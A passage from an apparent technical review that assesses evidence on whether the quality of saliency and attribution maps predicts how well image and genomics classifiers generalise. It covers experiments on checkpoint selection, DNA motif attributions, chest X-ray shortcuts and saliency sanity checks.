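The correlation on the birds depends almost entirely on AlexNet, an old architecture that had both the lowest accuracy (49.5%) and the lowest overlap. The other six networks show no consistent relation between the two. The tree results are more robust, but the seven networks differed very little in accuracy, classifying between 100 and 106 of the 108 test images correctly.

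Seven networks are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. For the bird correlation of 0.56, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.33 to 0.92, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to very strongly positive. Only the largest of the eight correlations, 0.79, has an interval that excludes zero (about 0.08 to 0.97). All eight are positive, but this adds little evidence because the four mapping methods were tested on the same networks and images.

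A team would want help choosing between models with similar scores, such as Inception-V3, DenseNet and ResNet-50, which scored 76.5%, 76.4% and 75.8% on the birds. ResNet-50 had a higher overlap than Inception-V3 under all four mapping methods, which might be a reason to prefer it. But DenseNet's overlap was higher than ResNet-50's under two of the methods and lower under the other two, so the choice between them would depend on the method. The experiment didn't test the models on unfamiliar photographs, so it can't show which of the three was the safest.

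Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, saving a copy after each one. Accuracy and overlap were positively correlated across these checkpoints for every network and mapping method, with values between 0.21 and 0.97. However, both quantities tend to rise as training proceeds, much as a child's height and vocabulary both rise with age. Tall children do not know more words than short children of the same age, and these correlations likewise can't show whether overlap separates equally trained or equally accurate networks. (A partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third quantity, would be more relevant.)

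### Choosing a checkpoint

The selection experiment is a more direct test. Jia and colleagues gave each checkpoint the score

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × annotation overlap

where both terms come from the validation data. With α = 1 the choice depends on accuracy alone, and with α = 0 on overlap alone. The researchers tried eleven values of α in steps of 0.1.

They used the tree images and deliberately made validation data scarce. In each run, they randomly assigned 20% of the images to training, 10% to validation and 70% to testing, or roughly 107, 53 and 374 images. They then trained a network for 50 epochs, chose the checkpoint with the highest score and measured its accuracy on the test images. They averaged the results over ten runs for each architecture.

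| Network | Accuracy alone | Overlap alone | Best α | Gain from best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18% | 79.95% | 82.06% | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 82.42% | 81.37% | 83.24% | 0.82 |
| Inception-V3 | 82.20% | 76.87% | 82.50% | 0.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.72% | 83.08% | 83.08% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.43% | 82.64% | 83.68% | 0.25 |
| SqueezeNet | 82.01% | 77.28% | 82.01% | 0 |
| VGG-11 | 84.42% | 83.71% | 84.78% | 0.36 |

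Six of the seven networks gained from the combined score, all by less than one percentage point. SqueezeNet did best with accuracy alone. Overlap alone gave worse results for every network except ResNet-18, and for Inception-V3 and SqueezeNet the drop was about five points. Jia and colleagues suggest that the experts' annotations may be biased or noisy.

Even these gains are optimistic, because the best α was chosen using the test results, and a team would have to fix α before seeing them. The best single value for all seven networks would have been 0.8, with an average gain of 0.27 points, or about one more correct answer in 374 images. Finding that value also required the test results. With α = 0.4, the average gain would have been about 0.05 points.

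Correlations across the checkpoints show an equally small benefit. For AlexNet, the correlation between the selection score and test accuracy rose from 0.74 with accuracy alone to 0.79 with the best mixture. For the other six networks, it rose by less than 0.02. SqueezeNet's correlation rose slightly even though the checkpoints chosen for it got no better. The correlation covers all 50 checkpoints, including poor ones from early in training that no team would choose, whereas selection depends on the order of the best few.

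### When validation images are scarce

The best reply to these criticisms is that a second signal is most useful when the first is noisy, and Jia and colleagues recommend their method particularly for teams with little validation data. With 53 validation images and an accuracy around 83%, the standard error is about 5 points, far more than the difference between two late checkpoints. Overlap could help even if it were only weakly related to generalisation, provided that its errors differed from those in measured accuracy. It also gives each annotated image a graded score, while accuracy records only whether the answer was right.

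Noise in accuracy may equally explain the gains. One validation image is worth 1.9 points of accuracy, so many of the 50 checkpoints probably tie. With α = 0.8, a checkpoint that gets one image fewer right needs an overlap about 0.075 higher to make up for it. That is a large difference, since the seven networks in the earlier comparison ranged only from 0.52 to 0.62 on the tree images with the same mapping method. At this setting, overlap therefore mostly breaks ties. Because overlap tends to rise during training, it will often select the later of two tied checkpoints, and a rule of taking the latest one might have worked as well. Validation loss, which reflects how confident each answer was, might also have worked as well, but the researchers compared their score only with accuracy.

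Their test of partial annotation raises more doubt. With AlexNet, they varied the share of validation images that had expert annotations. When they chose checkpoints by overlap alone, test accuracy was 82.3% with a tenth of the images annotated (about five) and 79.9% with all of them annotated. If overlap were a good measure of whether a checkpoint relied on the right evidence, more annotations should have improved the choice. The two-point difference probably arose by chance, and all seven gains were less than half that large.

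Marking the pixels of every tree also takes longer than recording whether a picture contains one, so a team with spare expert time could label more validation images instead. Doubling the validation set to 106 images would reduce the standard error of accuracy from about 5 percentage points to under 4. Marking pixels makes more sense when no more images exist, for example with a rare disease.

The experiment has a limitation that biases it against the diagnostic view. All the images came from one collection, so any shortcut in the training images would also have worked in the test images. Annotation overlap should be most useful when a shortcut stops working, as it did for the classifier that relied on "Posting". The small gains on the tree images are therefore weak evidence of how useful overlap would be under distribution shift.

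### Later tests

The selection experiment seems to have had little follow-up. *Leveraging explanation quality for model selection*, a worked example for the software library teex, repeats the procedure on photographs of four breeds of cat and dog, with mixed results. For a SqueezeNet, overlap alone correlated more strongly with test accuracy (0.91) than validation accuracy did (0.85). For a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images, the correlation was −0.33 for overlap alone and 0.97 for validation accuracy alone. The example's code trains new networks for every value of α, so some of the differences between values come from variation between training runs. The example leaves the choice of α open and suggests that a team could try a range of values and take the network that ranks first most often.

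Larger comparisons cast doubt on the general link between accuracy and overlap. Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared networks' maps on ImageNet with maps of the features that people considered important. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. This result and that of Jia and colleagues could both hold if overlap rises with accuracy among weak networks and falls among strong ones. However, a team choosing a network today is more likely to compare strong ones.

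How a network is trained can also affect agreement directly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that networks trained with a loss based on optimal transport, a mathematical theory of moving one distribution onto another, had maps closer to people's than any other network in the comparison. Their training used no human maps, but the comparison included a ResNet-50 trained to match them. As with CYBORG, a difference in overlap between networks trained with different losses may reflect the loss more than the evidence each network relies on.

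Cedro and Chlebus (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained 11 networks on each of three datasets, with three random seeds, and made explanation maps with five methods. The datasets were chest X-rays for COVID-19, chest X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and photographs of pets. To score a map, they took its highest-ranked pixels, as many as the expert had marked, and calculated the fraction that fell inside the marked region. A random map would score roughly the region's share of the image.

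| Dataset | Classification AUC | Marked share of the image | Overlap across networks and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.38 |
| Pet photographs | 0.85–1.00 | 0.30 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 |

Many of these scores are not far above a random map's, even for networks that classify almost perfectly. The pet photographs offer some support for the diagnostic view, since a ResNet-50 with an AUC of 1.00 also had the highest overlap for most methods. On the COVID-19 X-rays, however, the network with the lowest AUC had the highest Grad-CAM overlap. On the pneumothorax X-rays, two versions of ResNet-50 had the same Grad-CAM overlap, 0.017, although their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.77.

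Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax networks may rely on something outside the marked regions, which would be a serious concern in a hospital. But they point out that the regions are very small. The average region covers 709 pixels, while a single cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map covers 1,024, so a Grad-CAM map could not outline the region even if the network relied on nothing else. Some other methods give every pixel its own value and scored almost as low, so coarse maps cannot fully explain the low scores. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, which leaves open whether any of these networks would fail on X-rays from another hospital.

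## Explanation quality as a property separate from predictive performance

Human annotations are an uncertain standard for judging attribution maps, because a network may use good evidence that nobody marked. Genomics offers a firmer standard, because researchers can generate artificial DNA sequences, decide which letters determine the label, and check whether a network's maps highlight those letters. Such experiments are the main support for the view that explanation quality is separate from predictive performance, and that explanation scores show which network is worth explaining, not which predicts best.

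### A task with known answers

DNA is a string of four chemical letters. A sequence motif is a short pattern of letters that recurs, with small variations, at many places in the genome. Many motifs are binding sites for transcription factors, proteins that help to switch genes on and off. Biologists train networks to predict the result of an experiment from a DNA sequence, then search the attribution maps for motifs. A clear map can suggest which protein is involved, but a noisy map has high values at scattered letters, and a biologist can't tell which of them matter.

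Majdandzic and colleagues used an artificial task from Koo and Ploenzke (2021), *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*. It consists of 20,000 sequences, each with 200 random letters and some inserted motifs. The network has to distinguish positive sequences, which contain at least three motifs from a core set of five, from negative sequences, which contain motifs from a pool with 50 others.

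The researchers trained 390 small networks using 26 recipes that differed in their regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Some recipes blended pairs of training sequences, some added random noise, and some altered the sequences in whatever way most misled the network. Half the recipes used an exponential function in the network's first layer, and the rest used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

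After discarding every network with an AUROC below 0.97, the researchers had 327 left. They measured the quality of each network's maps with a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = (average importance at the true motif positions) / (average of the ten highest importance values elsewhere)

The divisor includes only the worst false alarms, so this is a demanding test. A ratio of 1 means that these false alarms are as strong as the typical true position.

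Majdandzic and colleagues found no correlation between test performance and this ratio. Two of their noise-based recipes had the same average AUROC of 0.976, but their ratios were 2.79 and 0.83. Each of the 13 recipes with an exponential activation function in the first layer had a higher ratio than the matching ReLU recipe. The ratio averaged 2.10 for the exponential recipes and 0.99 for the ReLU recipes, while the average AUROC was 0.978 for both groups. A design choice can therefore make the maps much clearer without changing accuracy on familiar data.

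### How accurate networks get noisy maps

Majdandzic and colleagues attribute the noise to benign overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training data but still predicts new data well. In ordinary overfitting, fitting those details makes the network's predictions on new data worse.

A one-number example shows how this can spoil a map. Suppose the right answer for any input x is x itself, and a network has learned

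f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The ripple never moves the output more than 0.01 from the right answer, so an accuracy test would hardly detect it. But the gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 with small changes in x, while the correct gradient is 1 everywhere. A map made from this network's gradients would be mostly noise, even though its predictions are nearly perfect.

There is a mathematical reason to expect such ripples. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) studied kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. They proved that with a fixed number of input features, overfitting to noisy data can be benign only if the learned function has large derivatives. In the benign case, the function is a smooth signal plus narrow spikes that reach the noisy training points and barely change it elsewhere.

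Haas and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks. However, their theorems concern regression with noisy labels, whereas the artificial DNA task is classification with labels that are correct by construction. Any overfitting on that task would have to involve chance patterns in the random letters. Majdandzic and colleagues did not measure how much their networks overfitted, so benign overfitting is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the noisy maps.

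### Scoring maps without knowing the answer

Biologists don't know the true motif positions in real DNA in advance, so they can't calculate the signal-to-noise ratio. Majdandzic and colleagues propose measuring attribution consistency instead, the extent to which the same local patterns recur across the maps of many sequences. They reason that a real motif should recur, while noise should fall on different letters each time.

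Both of their scores use the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD), which measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from a baseline distribution, Q:

KLD = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log₂(pₙ/qₙ)

Here p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to each outcome. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is large if P often produces outcomes that are rare under Q.

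The simpler score counts k-mers, which are stretches of k letters. Majdandzic and colleagues used k = 6, which gives 4,096 possible k-mers. They took the most important tenth of the positions in each sequence, extended each run of neighbouring positions by two letters at one end, and counted the 6-mers in the extended runs. The baseline was the frequency of each 6-mer across the full test sequences.

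Suppose only four k-mers exist, each making up a quarter of the baseline. In the highlighted runs of one network, a k-mer from a motif has a share of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each. The KLD is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25) = 1.04 − 0.40 = 0.64 bits. A second network highlights the four k-mers in shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which are close to the baseline, so its KLD is 0.03 bits. Unlike salience entropy, the KLD depends only on whether the highlighted patterns are the same from sequence to sequence, not on whether a map is concentrated in one place.

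The other score, k-attr-mean, uses the importance values themselves. Its calculation has five steps.

1. Correct the gradients. A network receives each DNA letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Real inputs always add up to 1 at each position, so training does not determine how the network would respond if all four numbers rose together. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, identified the resulting noise and a way to remove it. After the correction, the four importance values at each position add up to zero.
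2. Average the values over windows of three neighbouring positions, to include some local context.
3. Plot each position as a point in three dimensions, which is enough because any three of the values determine the fourth. The point's direction from the centre shows which letters the network favours there, and its distance shows how strongly.
4. Keep the most important tenth of the positions, and record how much importance lies in each direction, using a grid of small angular cells.
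5. Blur this distribution to make a baseline, then calculate the KLD between the original and the blurred version.

If the network repeatedly responds to the same motifs, the points form tight clusters and blurring changes their distribution a lot, so the KLD is high. If the points are already spread out, blurring changes little and the KLD is low.

### How well the scores track the true signal

Majdandzic and colleagues could compare both scores with the real signal-to-noise ratio on the artificial task. They report that the scores follow its general trend and that k-attr-mean is more sensitive. The table gives correlations with the ratio, calculated from the published averages for each recipe.

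| Measure | All 26 recipes | 13 exponential recipes | 13 ReLU recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| k-mer score | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| k-attr-mean score | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The k-attr-mean score does very well overall, largely because it separates exponential networks from ReLU networks. It still has some value for choosing among the exponential recipes, but almost none for choosing among the ReLU recipes, where the k-mer score does much better.

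Among the ReLU recipes, a higher AUROC did tend to go with clearer maps, which also complicates the claim that accuracy and map quality are unrelated. The correlation of 0.71 is a rough estimate because it comes from only thirteen averages (the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.91), and the correlations across individual networks may differ. The AUROC averages also lie between 0.973 and 0.983, since the researchers had removed the weaker networks. The experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to map quality across a varied set of good networks, but it provides little evidence about weak ones.

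The recipe with the best k-attr-mean consistency score ranked tenth of 26 for map clarity, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.78. The five recipes with the best scores averaged 2.16, compared with 1.55 for all 26. The score is better for making a shortlist than for choosing a winner, and Majdandzic and colleagues recommend the k-mer version as a quick way to eliminate most networks with poor maps.

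### Networks trained on real DNA

Majdandzic and colleagues scored 26 existing networks that predict chromatin accessibility, which is how open a stretch of DNA is to the proteins that bind it. The networks were trained on data from 15 human cell lines, collected with ATAC-seq, an experiment that measures accessibility. The researchers made maps for 3,968 sequences from one cell line and measured predictive performance by the correlation between predicted and measured values.

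Networks that predicted better tended to have less consistent maps. Across all 26 networks, the correlation between predictive performance and k-attr-mean, the consistency score, was −0.49. The best predictor, a version of the ResidualBind architecture, had a predictive correlation of 0.686 and a k-attr-mean of 0.257. The most consistent network had a k-attr-mean of 0.613 and a predictive correlation of 0.557. Differences in architecture seem to account for much of this pattern, since the ResidualBind networks generally predicted better and had less consistent maps than the plainer convolutional networks.

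Because no ground truth exists for these sequences, the researchers compared the maps by eye. Among networks that predicted about equally well, those with higher scores showed known motifs more clearly. This is encouraging, but it is a judgement about a few examples. Agreement with known biology is also hard to interpret. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) does not treat a similar comparison with known disease variants as validation, partly because it "confounds model quality with attribution quality". If a map lacks a known motif, the network may not have learned the motif, or the map may have failed to show what the network learned.

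### Choosing a network to explain

Majdandzic and colleagues recommend first keeping the networks that predict well, then choosing the one with the most consistent maps. If a team keeps the chromatin networks within 0.02 of the best correlation, three versions of ResidualBind remain, with correlations of 0.686, 0.670 and 0.667 and k-attr-mean scores of 0.257, 0.304 and 0.245. The team would choose the second, which has the most consistent maps and a correlation 0.016 below the best.

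A biologist looking for motifs might well accept that trade-off, because a false lead can waste months of laboratory work, but someone who only needs predictions has no reason to. The procedure selects networks for how reliable their explanations are, and neither experiment tested whether networks with more consistent maps predict better on unfamiliar DNA.

Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that consistency, even as a measure of explanation quality, can favour a network that has learned a few patterns well over one that has learned a broader set. In the example with four k-mers, a network that highlights only one of them has a KLD of 2 bits, and a network that highlights two equally has a KLD of 1 bit. If both k-mers belong to real motifs, the first network scores higher despite missing one of them. Requiring good predictions only reduces this risk, because a network may classify most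 sequences correctly without recognising every motif. The researchers suggest also measuring how varied the consistent patterns are.

They also mention that the effect of a motif can depend on its surroundings, so an accurate map may look inconsistent, and that a network that predicts many things at once may have too many patterns for the score to separate. Shortcuts are another problem because if a meaningless stretch of DNA recurs in the positive training sequences, a network that relies on it will have very consistent maps.

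### Training for clearer maps

A team can also try to produce clearer maps through training. In *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019) found that, on artificial sequences, deeper networks generalised better but had less interpretable attribution maps. They suspected that robustness, meaning that small changes to the input have little effect on the output, would indicate interpretable maps even where it did not affect generalisation. Regularisation, random noise and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead the network) all improved the maps, especially when data were scarce. This fits the ripple example, since a network with steep ripples can't be robust to small changes.

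*Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Labelson, Tripathy and Koo, 2021) compared regularisation techniques on artificial regulatory DNA. Good generalisation again did not imply good saliency maps, but this time there was no clear trade-off between the two. Well-tuned conventional regularisation gave both accurate predictions and clear maps, and did about as well as more elaborate techniques. Labelson and colleagues conclude that test performance alone is not enough for choosing a network to interpret.

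But the benefit of robust training varies. Among the exponential networks that Majdandzic and colleagues trained without batch normalisation (a technique that rescales values between layers), adding noise to the inputs raised the average signal-to-noise ratio from 1.72 to 2.49, while adversarial training lowered it to 1.15. A team therefore has to measure how robust training affects its own maps.

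### Explaining predictions of height

Reynolds and Pan tested explanations on a much larger problem. Their networks predicted height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 participants of the UK Biobank, a health research database. They added 400 artificial variants with four kinds of effect and counted how many appeared among the most important 1% of variants.

Plain gradient saliency found all the additive variants, where each copy has the same effect, and 99% of the dominant ones, where one copy is enough. But it found only 15% of the recessive variants, which need two copies, and 20% of those whose effect depends on another variant. Either the network had not learned the effects of the variants it missed or the saliency map had not shown them, and this measure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

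The share of dominant variants found depended heavily on the attribution method. On the same trained network, integrated gradients found 39% of them, and averaging its maps over noisy copies of the input raised that to 99%.

Reynolds and Pan also paired the real variants with an equal number of decoys, which they made by shuffling genotypes between participants. The number of decoys among the top variants estimates how many real ones are there by chance. For gradient saliency, they estimated that 92% of the real variants in the top 1% were truly associated with height, falling to 36% in the top 20%. They then trained ten networks with the same recipe and compared the importance of each variant. Depending on the method, its standard deviation across the networks was typically 38% to 46% of its average, so a ranking from any one network depends partly on chance in training. The study compares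 attribution methods, not candidate networks, so it provides no evidence on whether networks with better explanations predict height better.

### Where explanations are also predictions

In genomics, explanation reliability and predictive reliability partly overlap. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that people can read an attribution map as estimates of the effects of single-letter mutations. On this reading, a false peak is a wrong prediction about a mutated sequence, and an ordinary test set may not contain any such sequence.

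But a network with a bad gradient can still make good predictions. In the ripple example, the gradient can be as high as 11, yet increasing x by 1 changes the output by between 0.98 and 1.02. A mutation replaces a whole letter, which is a large step, so the network may predict its effect correctly even where the gradient is wrong. A biologist interested in particular mutations can run the mutated sequences through the network and compare the outputs.

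Some training methods may improve both kinds of reliability. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, trained ten networks on the same task, then trained a single "student" network to imitate the average and spread of their predictions. Averaging should cancel many of the ripples because they differ between networks. The students predicted more accurately than ordinary networks on most of the tasks, and their maps agreed better across random seeds.

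Zhou and colleagues also tested the students on mutated and shuffled sequences, which are forms of distribution shift. The students' predictions were closer to the average of the ten than ordinary networks' predictions were. However, Zhou and colleagues had no laboratory measurements for these sequences, so they used that average as the correct answer, and the students had been trained to imitate it. How well the students would predict the measured activity of mutated DNA is still unknown.

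## Evidence that good-looking explanations mislead about generalisation

Some hold that interpretability is separate from predictive performance, so a team can learn little from clear explanation maps about which network predicts best. Sceptics see a more serious risk that the maps could mislead the team, because a map can look right for a network that will fail on new data or wrong for one that will succeed.

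Viviano and colleagues initially expected networks that generalise well to have saliency maps that highlight the evidence a doctor would use. To test this, they trained networks to ignore everything else and checked whether the maps and the predictions improved together.

### Training networks to ignore the background

Each training image came with a mask showing which region should contain the evidence. The researchers compared ordinary training with five methods that use the mask. The simplest method trains only on masked images, with the pixels outside the region shuffled. Two others, GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), add a loss penalty for large gradients outside the region. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two classes' outputs, and RRR uses the gradient of the sum of the two classes' log probabilities.

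The other two methods work on the network's internal responses. Activation difference (ActDiff) gives the network both the original image and the shuffled version, and minimises

classification loss + λ × ‖o(shuffled image) − o(original image)‖

Here o is the list of values at a late layer, the bars give the size of the difference between the two lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A network that ignores the background produces the same values for both versions, so its penalty is zero. In the adversarial method, a second network learns to detect from these internal values whether the image was shuffled, and the first network learns to make that impossible.

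To score a map, the researchers selected as many of its highest-ranked pixels as there are pixels in the mask, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets. This is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If half of the top pixels fall inside the mask, the IoU is one third.

On the artificial images of crosses, overlap and generalisation mostly improved together, except in the network trained on masked images.

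### Two shortcuts in chest X-rays

The researchers then created shortcuts in real X-rays by choosing which patients to include. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from PadChest and a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. The validation and test data reversed these proportions, so a network that had learned to recognise the collection would do badly on them. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because the collections differed in areas far from the lungs, such as the shoulders.

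The second task was to detect pneumonia in X-rays that showed the chest from either the front or the back. In the training set, 90% of the images with pneumonia showed the same view, but most pneumonia cases in the test set showed the other view. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around signs of the disease.

The table shows average results on the test images over ten networks per method, with overlap measured on gradient maps.

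| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap (IoU) | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the pneumonia task, a team choosing by overlap would have picked GradMask, whose predictions were no better than guessing. The team would also have ranked RRR, with an AUC of 0.21, above ActDiff, with an AUC of 0.68. ActDiff greatly improved the predictions, although its maps were slightly worse.

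The heart results support the diagnostic view more. ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the predictions, and choosing by overlap would have led to a slightly better network than the ordinary one. But training on masked images gave the best average AUC, with slightly worse maps than ordinary training. The correlation between AUC and overlap across the six methods, calculated from the published averages, is between 0.19 and 0.49 for the heart task and between −0.70 and −0.12 for pneumonia, depending on how the researchers made the maps. Six averages are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but they show no dependable link.

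The researchers also trained networks on data without the planted shortcuts. In the heart task, GradMask raised overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94, so maps can improve with little gain in prediction.

The same results also give some support to the diagnostic view, which predicts higher overlap in networks trained without the shortcut. Ordinary heart networks had an overlap of 0.48 when trained without the shortcut and 0.40 when trained with it. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.17 and 0.10. The other two mapping methods gave differences in the same direction. Overlap might therefore be more informative among networks trained in the ordinary way than among networks whose training methods affect the maps differently. However, the test images also differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of the gap.

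Viviano and colleagues also found validation accuracy unreliable in a further experiment, where the validation data had the same shortcut as the training data. Ordinary heart networks had a validation AUC of 0.96 and a test AUC of 0.64. Networks trained on masked images had the lowest validation AUC of the six methods (0.93) and the highest test AUC (0.78). On this evidence, a team has no reason to prefer validation accuracy to maps when both come from data with the shortcut. The researchers recommend validating on data from a different environment, and note that a team can do this without knowing exactly what differs.

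### Shortcuts with no place of their own

The pneumonia data show that a shortcut can appear in the same part of an image as the signs of disease. When Viviano and colleagues subtracted the average X-ray of healthy patients from that of ill patients, the planted shortcut produced strong differences in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. The X-ray view changes how the whole chest looks, so a network can recognise it from the region where a doctor would look for pneumonia.

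Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from the average brightness of the n pixels in the lungs. Its gradient is 1/n at every lung pixel and zero everywhere else, so its saliency map covers only the lungs. The map is the same whether the brightness comes from fluid in the lungs or from the settings of the X-ray machine. A doctor would approve of the map, but the network would fail at a hospital whose machine produces brighter images.

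The researchers also explain how a sound network can have a map that looks wrong. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, searches for the same small patterns at every position. If it learns a useful pattern inside the mask, it may also respond to similar patterns outside it, even though training never rewarded it for using the background.

Someone selecting a model therefore cannot rely on high annotation overlap to rule out shortcuts. However, Viviano and colleagues tested only small medical datasets with large distribution shifts, and they caution that the relation between saliency maps and generalisation could be stronger elsewhere.

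### Maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map may also mislead because it reflects the input image more than the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and making a new map after each step. If a map explains the network, it should change a great deal as the network loses what it learned.

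Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. Both of these guided methods produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network.

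Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layer was enough to scramble which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it, but the shape of the object remained visible when the signs were ignored. With an all-black baseline, a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, because it does not differ from the baseline. The map of a white digit on a black background will therefore have the shape of the digit for almost any network.

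In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on test images, yet their integrated-gradients maps still showed the digits clearly. A network can therefore produce a clear map without having learned anything useful.

These results count against any explanation score based on a mapping method that is insensitive to the model's weights. Jia and colleagues used one such method, Guided Grad-CAM, among the four with which they measured annotation overlap, so their figures may reflect the images and architectures more than what the networks learned. The scores proposed by Crum and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which passed. The gradient maps in the chest X-ray table also passed, so insensitivity to weights does not explain the mismatch there.

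The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that passing this test is only a minimum requirement. The test compares a trained network with a random one, but a team has to choose between trained networks. A method could pass and still produce similar maps for a sound network and one that uses a shortcut.

Several later papers qualify the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adjusts two existing methods to make them more sensitive. One is layer-wise relevance propagation, whose original version still showed the outline of a bird after several groups of layers were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test itself,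 arguing that other factors can obscure the network's effect on its saliency map. On tasks designed to remove these factors, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients, so the choice of task may partly explain its original failure.

### Localisation before training

Even when a map responds to the weights, much of its appearance may come from the network's design. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) studied networks with an added rule inspired by the Game of Life, a grid simulation in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The rule adjusts a layer's output according to the activity around each position in the layer's input, and training cannot change it. They tested the rule on handwritten digits in a convolutional network and in a fully connected one, where every unit receives input from the whole image.

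Their explanation score is

log₁₀(average importance per digit pixel / average importance per background pixel)

A score of 0 means the digit and the background received equal importance, and a score of 1 means the digit received ten times as much. They also measured, without using gradients, whether the networks relied on the digit. They replaced the digit's pixels with random noise, separately replaced an equal number of background pixels, and compared the networks' accuracy in the two cases.

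| Network | Score before training | Score after training | Accuracy with noise on the digit | Accuracy with noise on the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 1.09 | 0.47 | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Convolutional with the rule | 0.89 | 1.13 | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Ordinary fully connected | 0.00 | 0.30 | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Fully connected with the rule | 0.36 | 0.71 | 85.3% | 79.8% |

Before training, the ordinary convolutional network gave digit pixels about 12 times the importance of background pixels. Training reduced this to about 3 times. An importance map concentrated on the object therefore does not show that the network has learned to use the object.

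Cohen and Gilmore conclude that the convolutional network with the rule does rely on the digit. It lost far more accuracy from noise on the digit than from noise on the background, and its score stayed high (1.28) when they removed the rule's direct contribution to the gradient. The fully connected network with the rule lost more accuracy from noise on the background, and its gradient almost vanished without the rule's contribution. Its maps emphasised the digit because of a sensitivity built into the rule.

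The noise test also has a weakness. Random specks on a black background can resemble pieces of a digit, so accuracy may fall even if the network doesn't normally rely on the background. Still, the test directly measures the effect on predictions, which a gradient map doesn't.

Another comparison in the same preprint is more relevant to model selection. Cohen and Gilmore tested variants of the convolutional network on images with several kinds of noise absent from training. The ordinary version scored 98.9% on clean images and 76.4% on noisy ones. A variant that mixed a local average of each layer's input into its output scored 98.8% and 87.2%. Their explanation scores were 0.47 and 0.48, so nobody could have predicted the 11-point difference on noisy images from clean accuracy or explanation scores. A variant with a different filter had an explanation score of only 0.04 but classified 86.7%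 of the noisy images correctly. The network with the Game of Life rule had the highest explanation score and the highest accuracy on noisy images (91.7%), so a high explanation score can accompany good generalisation. These are small networks on an easy task, and noise is only one kind of distribution shift.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

People usually inspect maps for something out of place. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether this works when the inspector doesn't know what the shortcut is. The researchers used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which networks estimated the stage of bone development. In each dataset, they added one of three shortcuts to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred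 background.

To confirm that the networks had learned the shortcut, they added it to test images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class with the shortcut, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three shortcuts.

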